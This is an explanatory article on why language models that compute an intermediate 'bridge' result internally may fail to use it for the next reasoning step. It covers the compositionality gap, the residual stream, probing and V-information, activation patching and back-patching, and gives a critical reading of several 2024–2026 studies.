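# Latent intermediate answers: why a result present inside a language model may be unusable by the next reasoning step

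## How a language model carries a result from one step to the next

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first fact supplies the subject of the second. For example, answering "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, can write that Dallas is in Texas before it gives the answer. It can also reply "Austin" straight away, in which case any work it does on Texas stays inside the model, in numbers the user never sees.

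A language model can work out an intermediate result internally and use it in the next step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, as it completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a pattern of activity that represented Texas, between the patterns for Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas pattern and activated one for California, taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on the intermediate result, though the tracing also showed a shortcut operating alongside the two-step path.

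But models often fail to combine two facts even when they can recall both. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 first steps and all 20 second steps right, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing. Typically, the models gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In that case, the model appears to have found Denmark but not looked up its capital.

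A *hop* is one step of a multi-step question, usually looking up one fact. The *bridge entity* is the answer to the first hop, which the second hop needs as its input. It is Texas in one example and Denmark in the other. The standard example in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) is a question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. A *latent intermediate answer* is the result of a step that the model computes internally but does not write down. A *stated intermediate result* is one that appears in the model's visible text.

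A *chain of thought* is text in which a model writes out its steps before the final answer, and *no-CoT* means answering without one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compares the two using invented characters. In one example, the model has to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. With a chain of thought, the correct response is that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. Without one, the correct response is just "Showing", so the model has to identify Hay and use that result without writing it down.

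### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named the failure in 2022. Their *compositionality gap* is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those questions for which it gets every separate hop right:

gap = 1 − (questions with all hops and the combination right) ÷ (questions with all hops right)

Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three small models above, answered every single-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, so its gap on that small test is 40%.

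Press and colleagues measured the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently missed combinations whose parts they could answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models, using short prompts that gave ten worked examples and then a new case. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models, and there was none between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one.

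The gap was smaller in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It fell from 49% in OpenAI's GPT-4o to 18% in o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation with a budget of 2,000 tokens for written reasoning, but only from 41% to 31% in the corresponding pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that o4-mini's design is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of its gain came from the written steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

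A less quoted result from the same work seems more telling. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. How often the model could do all the hops of a task was uncorrelated with how often it could also combine them.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that one correct answer to a sub-question does not show that the model can reliably recall the fact, especially within a longer question. Some of the gap may therefore reflect unreliable recall rather than a failure to combine facts. The gap can also understate failures to combine facts, because a model can answer a combined question correctly through a memorized shortcut, without using a bridge entity. The gap measures only outcomes, so finding where a bridge entity could get lost requires looking at how the model is built.

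### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all of today's large language models are *transformers*. A transformer handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied two-hop questions in open models with between 32 and 80 layers. One trip through the whole stack is a *forward pass*, which ends with the model predicting the next token.

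Each layer in this count has two parts. An *attention* part moves information between token positions, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately.

The list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token position is called the *hidden state*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the hidden state and adding the result to it, rather than replacing it. The running sum at a position, from the first layer to the last, is the *residual stream*. All the layers communicate through this stream, which does no computing itself. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can in principle read what layer 8 added. But the stream has limited room. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens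 of thousands in large ones, and the components that share it far outnumber its dimensions.

In the earliest layers, the residual stream at each position encodes little more than the token there. By the last layer, it holds a prediction of the next token, which the model reads off with a fixed matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the layers in between as gradually adding what the model has worked out to the stream. A latent intermediate answer such as "Texas" must form somewhere in these middle layers. Researchers look for it there with probes (small classifiers that read a chosen quantity from hidden states) and activation patching (swapping one hidden state for another to see what changes).

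An attention layer computes a *query* at the position receiving information, and a *key* and a *value* at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the layer copies into the stream at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the layer therefore determines which positions to copy from separately from what it copies.

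A model writes its text one token at a time, and a standard transformer never revises the positions it has already processed. Recomputing their keys and values for every new token would be wasteful, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache*. Filippova, Grangier and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic KV Routing* that this cache takes up a great deal of memory, which makes it a large part of the cost of running a model. The cache normally holds separate entries for each layer, which matters a good deal for intermediate results.

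### Three routes for an intermediate result

Suppose a 32-layer model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and forms "Texas" in layer 8, at the position of the token "Dallas". The layer numbers are invented, but Biran and colleagues observed this order of events in typical successful cases: the bridge entity (here "Texas") forms at the end of the phrase that describes it, information moves to the last token of the prompt, and the final answer forms there in later layers.

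The simplest route is upward through the layers at the same position. Layers 9 to 32 above "Dallas" all receive a residual stream that contains Texas, at full width and without loss. The result can reach only these remaining layers, because earlier ones, such as layer 5, have already run at that position and will not run there again.

Attention opens a route *across*, to later positions. When the model works on the final "is", attention there can fetch Texas from the position of "Dallas". But the layers have to match: attention in layer 9 works from what layer 8 left behind, attention in layer 10 from what layer 9 left behind, and so on. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the rule compactly. With h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, attention allows

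h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), for every position j that is the same as i or comes later.

Information can move from one position to any later one, but each move also takes it up one layer. It cannot move to earlier positions or lower layers. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that, oddly, a lower layer at the next position cannot access the higher-level results already computed for earlier positions.

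If Texas forms in layer 28 instead of layer 8, only layers 29 to 32 can use it, whether at the "Dallas" position or at any later one. Generating more tokens does not help, because at each new token, layer 10 can read only layer 9's output from the "Dallas" position, which does not yet contain Texas. If the model can look up state capitals only in its middle layers, it cannot use a latent Texas in layer 28 for the second hop.

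The remaining route goes *out and back in*. The model writes "Texas" as a token, and the token re-enters at the bottom of the stack at the next position, just as if the user had typed it:

h(i, top layer) → prediction → written token → h(i+1, bottom layer).

Once the model has written "Texas", all 32 layers can work on it as an ordinary word of input. In a standard transformer, writing a result out as text is the only way to get it from a later layer back to an earlier one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds its argument on this point. Computation that is not written out can only move "up" to later layers or "right" to later positions in the text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought.

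The written route can carry only a little information per token. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000. That is plenty for the name of a state but very little for a half-formed result, such as a strong leaning towards Texas with some weight left on Oklahoma, because the model must commit to one token and the rest of the prediction is not fed back in. The route also requires the model to write the result down. If the model is instructed to answer immediately, it writes the answer first, so the bridge entity can be carried only by the routes up and across.

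Tirosh and colleagues tested how much a transformer is limited by having no path from its top layers back to the bottom. In their task, each step depends on the one before: the model sees a starting arrangement of five objects and a list of reshufflings, and must give the final arrangement. A tiny two-layer transformer could handle up to 6 reshufflings but was reduced to guessing at 12, even after eight times the normal amount of training. They then gave a model of the same depth a feedback channel that returned its whole prediction to the bottom layer together with the token. When trained step by step, this model solved every length in its training range, up to 16. A two-layer model solving an artificial puzzle is very different from a commercial model, but the comparison isolates the cause fairly well, because the feedback channel helped and extra training barely did.

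### Models that open another way down

The three routes describe the standard transformer, but developers have begun to change that design. In *continuous latent chain of thought*, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. Information can then pass from the last layer back to the first in a form that people can't read. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The result still only moves upward, in effect through a taller stack, but the layers repeat, so a "Texas" that forms late in one loop is available to the early layers in the next.

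*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be a looped transformer. OpenAI has not published the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

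Pachocki also does not specify in that sentence whether the figure covers the computation behind one token or a whole answer. In a looped model the difference can be large, depending on what early loops can read from the key-value cache. If attention in an early loop can read what the last loop stored at previous positions, a result can pass repeatedly from late computation at one position to early computation at the next without appearing as text. The old restriction still holds if early loops can read only what early loops stored at those positions.

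## Present, decodable and used: three different claims

When a model gets a two-hop question wrong, it may have failed to find the bridge entity, or it may have found it and failed to use it. To tell which, researchers examine hidden states, and what they find there can support claims of very different strength. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the three claims are these:

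- Texas is *present* in a hidden state if the vector carries information about which US state the prompt refers to, in any form whatever.
- Texas is *decodable* if an outside tool can recover it from the vector alone, including on prompts that played no part in building the tool.
- Texas is *used* if changing it would change the answer in the way the task implies, for example to Sacramento when California replaces it.

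Information must be present in the model to be decodable or used. But neither decodable nor used implies the other, because a tool can recover information that the later layers do not use, and the later layers can use information that the tool cannot recover.

*Usable* means that the model's later layers could work with the information if it were in the right place and form. It may still go unused, for example because it forms too late.

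### Information depends on the reader

The claim that a result is present in a hidden state is very weak. In Shannon's information theory, a hidden state carries information about the bridge entity if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about that entity. The word "Dallas" already settles that the bridge entity is Texas, so the hidden state in the first layer carries this information before the model has looked anything up. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on the prompt can add to this information. This measure therefore can't distinguish a model that has found Texas from one that has only read "Dallas".

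Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. One of their examples is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing. The measure therefore starts from a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to apply. For a quantity Y and an observation X,

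H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any method f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no observation) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that method f assigns to the true value of Y given X. The second line defines *V-information*, which measures how much X improves the best prediction of Y that methods in V can make. If V contains every possible method, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a certain family of linear methods, it is proportional to the R² of linear regression.

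Suppose the bridge entity is one of 50 US states, all equally common. Without the hidden state, the best prediction has an average log loss of log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits. If the best method in V can use the hidden state to always give the right US state a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits, so the hidden state holds about 5.49 bits of V-information. If no method in V does better than guessing, the hidden state holds no V-information, even though its Shannon mutual information with the bridge entity might still be the full 5.64 bits.

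Computation can create V-information. Decryption creates it for a human reader, and a layer that turns "Dallas" into an easily readable "Texas" creates it for the layers above. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a highly nonlinear encoding holds a lot of information but a limited reader can extract little of it.

This gives "usable" a fairly exact meaning if V is the set of functions that the model's remaining layers can compute. Nobody can list those functions for a real model, so researchers substitute their own decoder, usually a simple classifier. The decoder may extract information that the later layers cannot, or miss information that they can extract.

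### Probes and the logit lens

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts with known bridge entities and saves the hidden state at one layer and position for each prompt. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the bridge entity from the saved vector, without changing the model. The classifier is usually linear and scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on prompts not used in training.

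The *logit lens* needs no training. It passes a hidden state from a middle layer through the model's final normalization and output matrix, as if the state had come from the last layer. If "Texas" gets a high score, the information is already in the form the model uses for its output. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a middle layer may hold it in some other form.

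A probe has the opposite weakness, since it can learn the task by itself. A classifier trained on hidden states for "Dallas", "Houston" and "El Paso" could memorize that all three belong with Texas, even if the model had never made the connection. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them word by word.

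They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's high control score shows that it could have reached that accuracy by memorizing.

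The check can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). This matters because claims about where a latent intermediate answer forms often rely on comparing probe scores across layers.

Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as one. But they have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the random labels. But each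 label depends only on which word appears, which hidden states usually record very clearly, so some of the control score may come from the model rather than the probe.

For bridge entities, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on cities that were absent from its training data, since memorizing the answer for Dallas does not help it with Lubbock.

### Changing a hidden state

Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's behavior changes. If the model predicts words just as well without part-of-speech information, it was not relying on that information, however easily a probe could read it. They tested BERT, an early transformer, and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered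 to the task.

In the simplest case, the property lies along one direction in the space of hidden states. With v for a vector of length one in that direction, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with

h − (v · h) v

which leaves everything else in h unchanged. Any removal disturbs the model somewhat, so a fair test also removes a random direction and compares the damage.

Activation patching replaces the whole vector:

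1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run the model on a target prompt up to a chosen layer and position.
3. Overwrite the hidden state there with one of the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the answer with the one from an unpatched run.

The source and target are usually in the same layer, but they do not have to be. Back-patching, for example, moves a hidden state from a late layer to an earlier one.

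How we should interpret a successful patch depends on where the patched hidden state came from. If a hidden state from a question about Oakland changes the answer about Dallas from Austin to Sacramento, the change is specific and hard to get by accident. A change is harder to interpret if the hidden state came from a more successful run of the same question and only turned a wrong answer into a right one. The patch might have supplied the missing result, made the model reason differently, or disturbed it in a way that happened to help.

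### Present and used: the state between the city and the capital

The best-supported case is the capitals task. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave 100 prompts like the one about Dallas to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The bridge entity was a US state in half the prompts and a country in the rest. They analyzed the model with *transcoders*, trained stand-ins for its MLPs that split the computation into *features*, each of which responds to a fairly specific kind of content. They then used *attribution graphs* to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and kept the 40 to 80 most influential features in each graph. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, described these features and grouped the related ones.

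The procedure found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 prompts, and Patel and colleagues found such features by hand in two of the other three. Switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it.

Both effects also appeared on prompts that the model had answered wrongly. In those cases, the model had apparently found the right state or country, and this was pushing it toward the right capital, but too weakly to produce the correct answer. So the model failed on some prompts even though it had found the bridge entity.

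The steering shows that the answer depends on the bridge features, but not that swapping in different ones would produce the corresponding capital. Lindsey and colleagues' swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence for that. Patel and colleagues also did not report switching off an unrelated group of features for comparison, which would show how much of the drop comes from simply disturbing the model.

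The method works well when the intermediate result has an obvious name, but on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names resembling a step of arithmetic. It can also miss a bridge entity, depending on how it divides up the computation. For a prompt about Burlington, the analysis based on transcoder features produced a group for Vermont, but the one based on the model's individual neurons did not. Failure to find an intermediate result is therefore weak evidence that the model never computed it.

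### Decodable but not expressed: Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for cases where a probe can recover the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. The quantity here is a final answer and not a bridge entity, but the distinction between decodable and used is the same. Their test items were 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, set in fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary questions, in which the facts agree with common sense, and applied it unchanged to the 80 items. Their measure is

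gap = probe accuracy − accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers

In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. For Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 99.4% and 50%.

Ding and Zhang require more than high accuracy before they say that a hidden state "encodes" an answer. The probe must also give the opposite answer when the question swaps cause and effect, and comparison probes built from nonsense prompts or random directions must do no better than chance. They ran several further checks:

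- "Yes" was the correct answer to 47.5% of the questions, so always giving the same answer would not explain the models' scores.
- The probe still scored at least 91.9% at layers fixed in advance, so the result does not depend on picking the best layer.
- A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang gave a selectivity of 30 to 36 points.
- The logit lens scored only 50% to 58.3% on the middle layers.

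The last result illustrates V-information. A linear probe could read the answer from those layers almost perfectly, but the model's own output step did little better than a coin toss when applied to the same layers.

The evidence on whether the model uses this information is mixed. At layer 27 of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ding and Zhang removed the direction that separated each question from its reversed version. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the direction influences the output. But moving the hidden state along it changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 points.

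They also took the 42 questions that this model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state with one from a similar commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This made 57.1% of the answers right, against 31% with a hidden state from a random question. Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the transferred state carries enough causal information to correct the answer. A simpler explanation is that the patched model gives the other question's answer, because layer 27 is the model's last layer and only the output step remains. The 57.1% would then be how often the two questions had the same answer.

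A more serious problem with the headline gap, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that the label their probe learned is partly mixed up with the format of the question. The data contain each question in a forward and a reversed version, so a probe could score well by recognizing the version. The probe's 96.9% accuracy on even the half-billion-parameter model is a little suspicious. Ding and Zhang built stricter items to test whether the probe was detecting the label or the format. On these items, the probe for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right every time, but so were the model's own answers, so this cleaner test shows no gap between them.

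The format of the answer matters, though. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% when it had to answer an ordinary causal question with yes or no, and 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows, one pointing from cause to effect and one pointing the other way. This comparison, which does not rely on a probe, suggests that a model can have information that it can use for one kind of answer but not for another.

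### Recoverable by patching: arithmetic after a failed chain of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to find out whether a model that reasons to a wrong answer still contains the information needed for the right one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

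They ran each question twice. In the source run, the model wrote out a chain of thought, and they saved the hidden states for every token it wrote, at about half the layers. In the target run, they told the model to give only the final number. For each saved state, they replaced the hidden state at the last position of the target prompt, in the same layer, with the saved one, let the model continue writing, and checked the last number it wrote.

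| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

One example problem is to work out how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. The chain of thought left out the number of cats and gave an answer of six days. A patch from an early word in that chain led the model to write a new solution that included all three cats and gave the correct answer, two days.

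Patches typically succeed as in this example, where the model writes a new solution. After a patch, it often ignored the instruction to give only a number and started reasoning in writing. In Llama, the answer was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led to a full written solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it led to a bare answer, hardly better than the 8.7% for answering directly with no patch. Patches also worked more often when they came from the first quarter of the chain of thought (33.6%) than from the last (22%), although most of the intermediate results should exist by the end. This suggests that many patches gave the model another chance to work out the answer rather than supplying a finished one.

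### One success among thousands of attempts

The 99.5% figure counts a question as recovered if any patch works, and this makes it a poor guide to what the model had available. With m independent attempts, each with a probability p of succeeding by accident, the chance of at least one accidental success is

1 − (1 − p)^m

A model with 28 layers has 28 × 28 = 784 combinations of source and target layer. If each combination independently has a 0.5% chance of a spurious hit on a question, an experimenter who tried them all would appear to recover the answer to about 98% of the questions (1 − 0.995^784 ≈ 0.98), even if the hidden states contained no information about the answers.

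The GSM8K study kept the layer the same but tried every token. Llama's chains of thought on these problems average about 179 tokens, so with 16 layers there are nearly 2,900 attempts per question. If the attempts were independent, an accidental success rate below 0.2% per attempt would be enough to produce 99.5%. The effective number of attempts is smaller because neighboring tokens have similar hidden states. But the search also has a great advantage over the model because it can use an answer key to choose which result to keep.

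Several controls can separate a real recovery from a lucky one:

| Control | What it tests | In the GSM8K study? |
|---|---|---|
| Same location for every question | Whether success depends on a new search each time | Yes |
| Location chosen on some questions and scored on others | Whether the choice was fitted to the test questions | No |
| Hidden states from unrelated questions | Whether the patch carries this question's content or only a general push to reason | No |
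| Random vectors | Whether any disturbance would do | Partly |

The result for a fixed location is the most reassuring of these. Mehrafarin and colleagues looked for the single combination of layer and relative position that worked for the most questions. When the model could write enough text, the best combination recovered 71% or 80% of them, depending on the length allowed. They chose and scored it on the same questions, but with 1,319 questions, this should inflate the figure by only a few points, so luck cannot explain most of the effect. Still, 80% is below the 84.6% that Llama achieved with an ordinary chain of thought, and this location lies in the first quarter of the chain. The patch may do little more than switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning. Patching in hidden states from unrelated questions would test this directly.

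The random-vector control took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each saved state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the hidden state matters. But each question had about 650 successful patches, so if the random successes were spread evenly, nearly every question would still have at least one. They probably cluster on the easier questions, but the study does not report how many questions a full search with random vectors would solve, which is the number to compare with 99.5%.

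A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks and clarified the role of selection. For each question, they sorted the saved states by whether patching them in gave the correct answer. They combined the averages of the two groups into a direction pointing toward the successful states and away from the failed ones, then turned the direct prompt's hidden state to point that way. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, higher than with a chain of thought.

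But building each direction required the correct answer to the question it was tested on. Some tasks have only two possible answers, such as true and false. On those tasks, a state counts as "successful" if it makes the model give the right word, so the direction can encode the answer without any reasoning.

The gain disappeared when the direction did not come from the question's own sorted states. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, even though it was built using the answer key for those same questions. A model trained to predict the direction from the prompt alone also did no better than direct answering. The averaged direction's failure suggests that these late-layer directions contain something specific to each question, not just a general instruction to reason, but it does not show that the model could find that information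 by itself.

One result from the follow-up generalized to questions outside the training data, where a linear probe partly predicted which saved states would work. Given one successful and one failed state from the same task, it ranked the successful one higher about 84% of the time in Llama and 80% in Qwen. Using such a probe to choose the patch for a new question, without access to the correct answer, would provide the held-out test that the GSM8K study lacks.

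## Results that arrive too late in the network

A model can work out the bridge entity and still miss the second hop if it works out the bridge entity too far up the stack. The argument has three premises:

1. A model looks up a given kind of fact only in certain layers.
2. It sometimes works out the bridge entity only after those layers.
3. Within one forward pass, computation runs only upward, so an earlier layer can never work on a later layer's result.

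If all three premises hold, a model can compute the bridge entity and store the fact it needs about that entity, yet be unable to retrieve the fact before it answers. Premise 3 follows from the design of a standard transformer. The other two are claims about what training produces, and they may be true of some models and facts but not others. For instance, computing the bridge entity late would do no harm in a model that kept a second copy of every fact in its last layers.

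### A ten-layer example

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Suppose a model has ten layers, stores facts about marriages in layers 3 to 6, and forms "John Lennon" in layer 7, at the token "Imagine". Only layers 8 to 10 remain after that at the same token, and they contain no facts about spouses.

Later positions do not help. At the final "is", attention in layers 3 to 6 reads the output of layers 2 to 5 at "Imagine", which does not yet include Lennon. Layer 8 is the first that can retrieve Lennon, but layer 6 is the last that could have looked up his wife.

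In general, if the bridge entity forms in layer b and the last layer that can look up the second fact is layer m, the second hop requires b < m. In the example, m is 6, so the representation of Lennon must form by layer 5. Attention in layer 6 can then copy it to the token "is", and the MLP in the same layer can look up his wife.

Writing down "John Lennon" removes the problem, because layers 3 to 6 then process it as they would any name in the prompt.

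| How the model gets "John Lennon" | Layers that can work on it | Those with facts about spouses |
|---|---|---|
| Forms it in layer 4 | 5 to 10 | 5 and 6 |
| Forms it in layer 7 | 8 to 10 | None |
| Writes it as a token | 1 to 10, at the new position | 3 to 6 |

If premise 3 causes the failure, relaxing it should help. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), a study of looped models, cites a 2025 experiment in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved multi-hop answers.

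### Larger models and the second hop

Yang and colleagues found early evidence that the second hop was weaker than the first. They tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on 45,595 two-hop prompts and measured each hop separately.

To test the first hop, the researchers changed a prompt about "the singer of 'Thriller'" to one about "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" became more likely at the end of that phrase. To test the second hop, they shifted the hidden state there in the direction that raised the score for "Stevie" fastest, and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Either check would succeed 50% of the time by chance. The table shows how often each check succeeded in each model's best layer.

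| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggested this might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or training.

The timing argument would explain the result, but the experiment did not test whether the bridge entity came late. The flat second row may also be partly due to the measure. The nudge makes the hidden state look more like the model is about to write "Stevie", but later layers may use a different form to look up his mother. The pattern is also not a general rule about scale, since Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the compositionality gap shrank with size in Llama 3.

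### The order of events in *Hopping Too Late*

Biran and colleagues looked for the layers where each entity appears. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from a fragment alone, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", because those questions allow a shortcut.

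They then compared successes with failures. In a failure, the model answered both hops correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong. There were between 202 and 595 failures per model.

The study read the hidden states with *Patchscopes*, which gets the model itself to describe what a hidden state contains. A new prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder with the hidden state, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the state counts as encoding him.

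In successful cases, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as the timing argument assumes. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared in layer 8.9 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it. The final answer first appeared in layer 13.5, at the last position.

The evidence that failures come from lateness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but the difference was large only in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 against layer 8.9). In the other three of those models, the delay was 0.2 to 2.1 layers. In the remaining two of the six, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

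Biran and colleagues also found that information tended to move to the last position earlier in failures. In Llama 3 8B, they first detected this movement in layer 7.5 on average, compared with 10.2 in successes. The model may therefore be passing on the description of the bridge entity before it has identified the entity. But part of the test was looser for failures. When they blocked attention between the two positions, any change in the output counted as evidence of movement in a failure, whereas in a success the answer had to become wrong. This would make the movement seem earlier in failures even if it was not.

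Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer from the last position in 33% to 65% of failures. The model may have completed the second hop and then output another answer, in which case timing was not the problem. Or it may have completed the second hop only in the new prompt, where the copied state passed through more layers. The second explanation would fit the timing argument well, but the decoding results do not show which one is right.

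### Back-patching

To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues ran a prompt, saved the hidden state at one position in a late layer, and ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. In the ten-layer example, the state at "Imagine" after layer 7 would become the input to layer 3. Layers 3 to 6 would then run again, this time with Lennon already present.

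Back-patching at the end of the bridge entity's description repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model. At the last position of the prompt, it repaired 36% to 62%.

These figures count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, so they have the same selection problem as the searches over patches on GSM8K. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of the failures would count as repaired. Biran and colleagues left the problem of how to choose the pair in advance to future work, and they did not present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

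The layers at which patches worked are more informative than the totals. In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at the last position mostly moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if results arrive too late. At the end of the description, however, the best source layers were low in the network, and Biran and colleagues think these patches helped the model with the *first* hop. Back-patching also adds computation, since a state moved from layer 20 to layer 8 passes through twelve extra layers. A corrected answer therefore shows that more depth helped, but not which result had been late.

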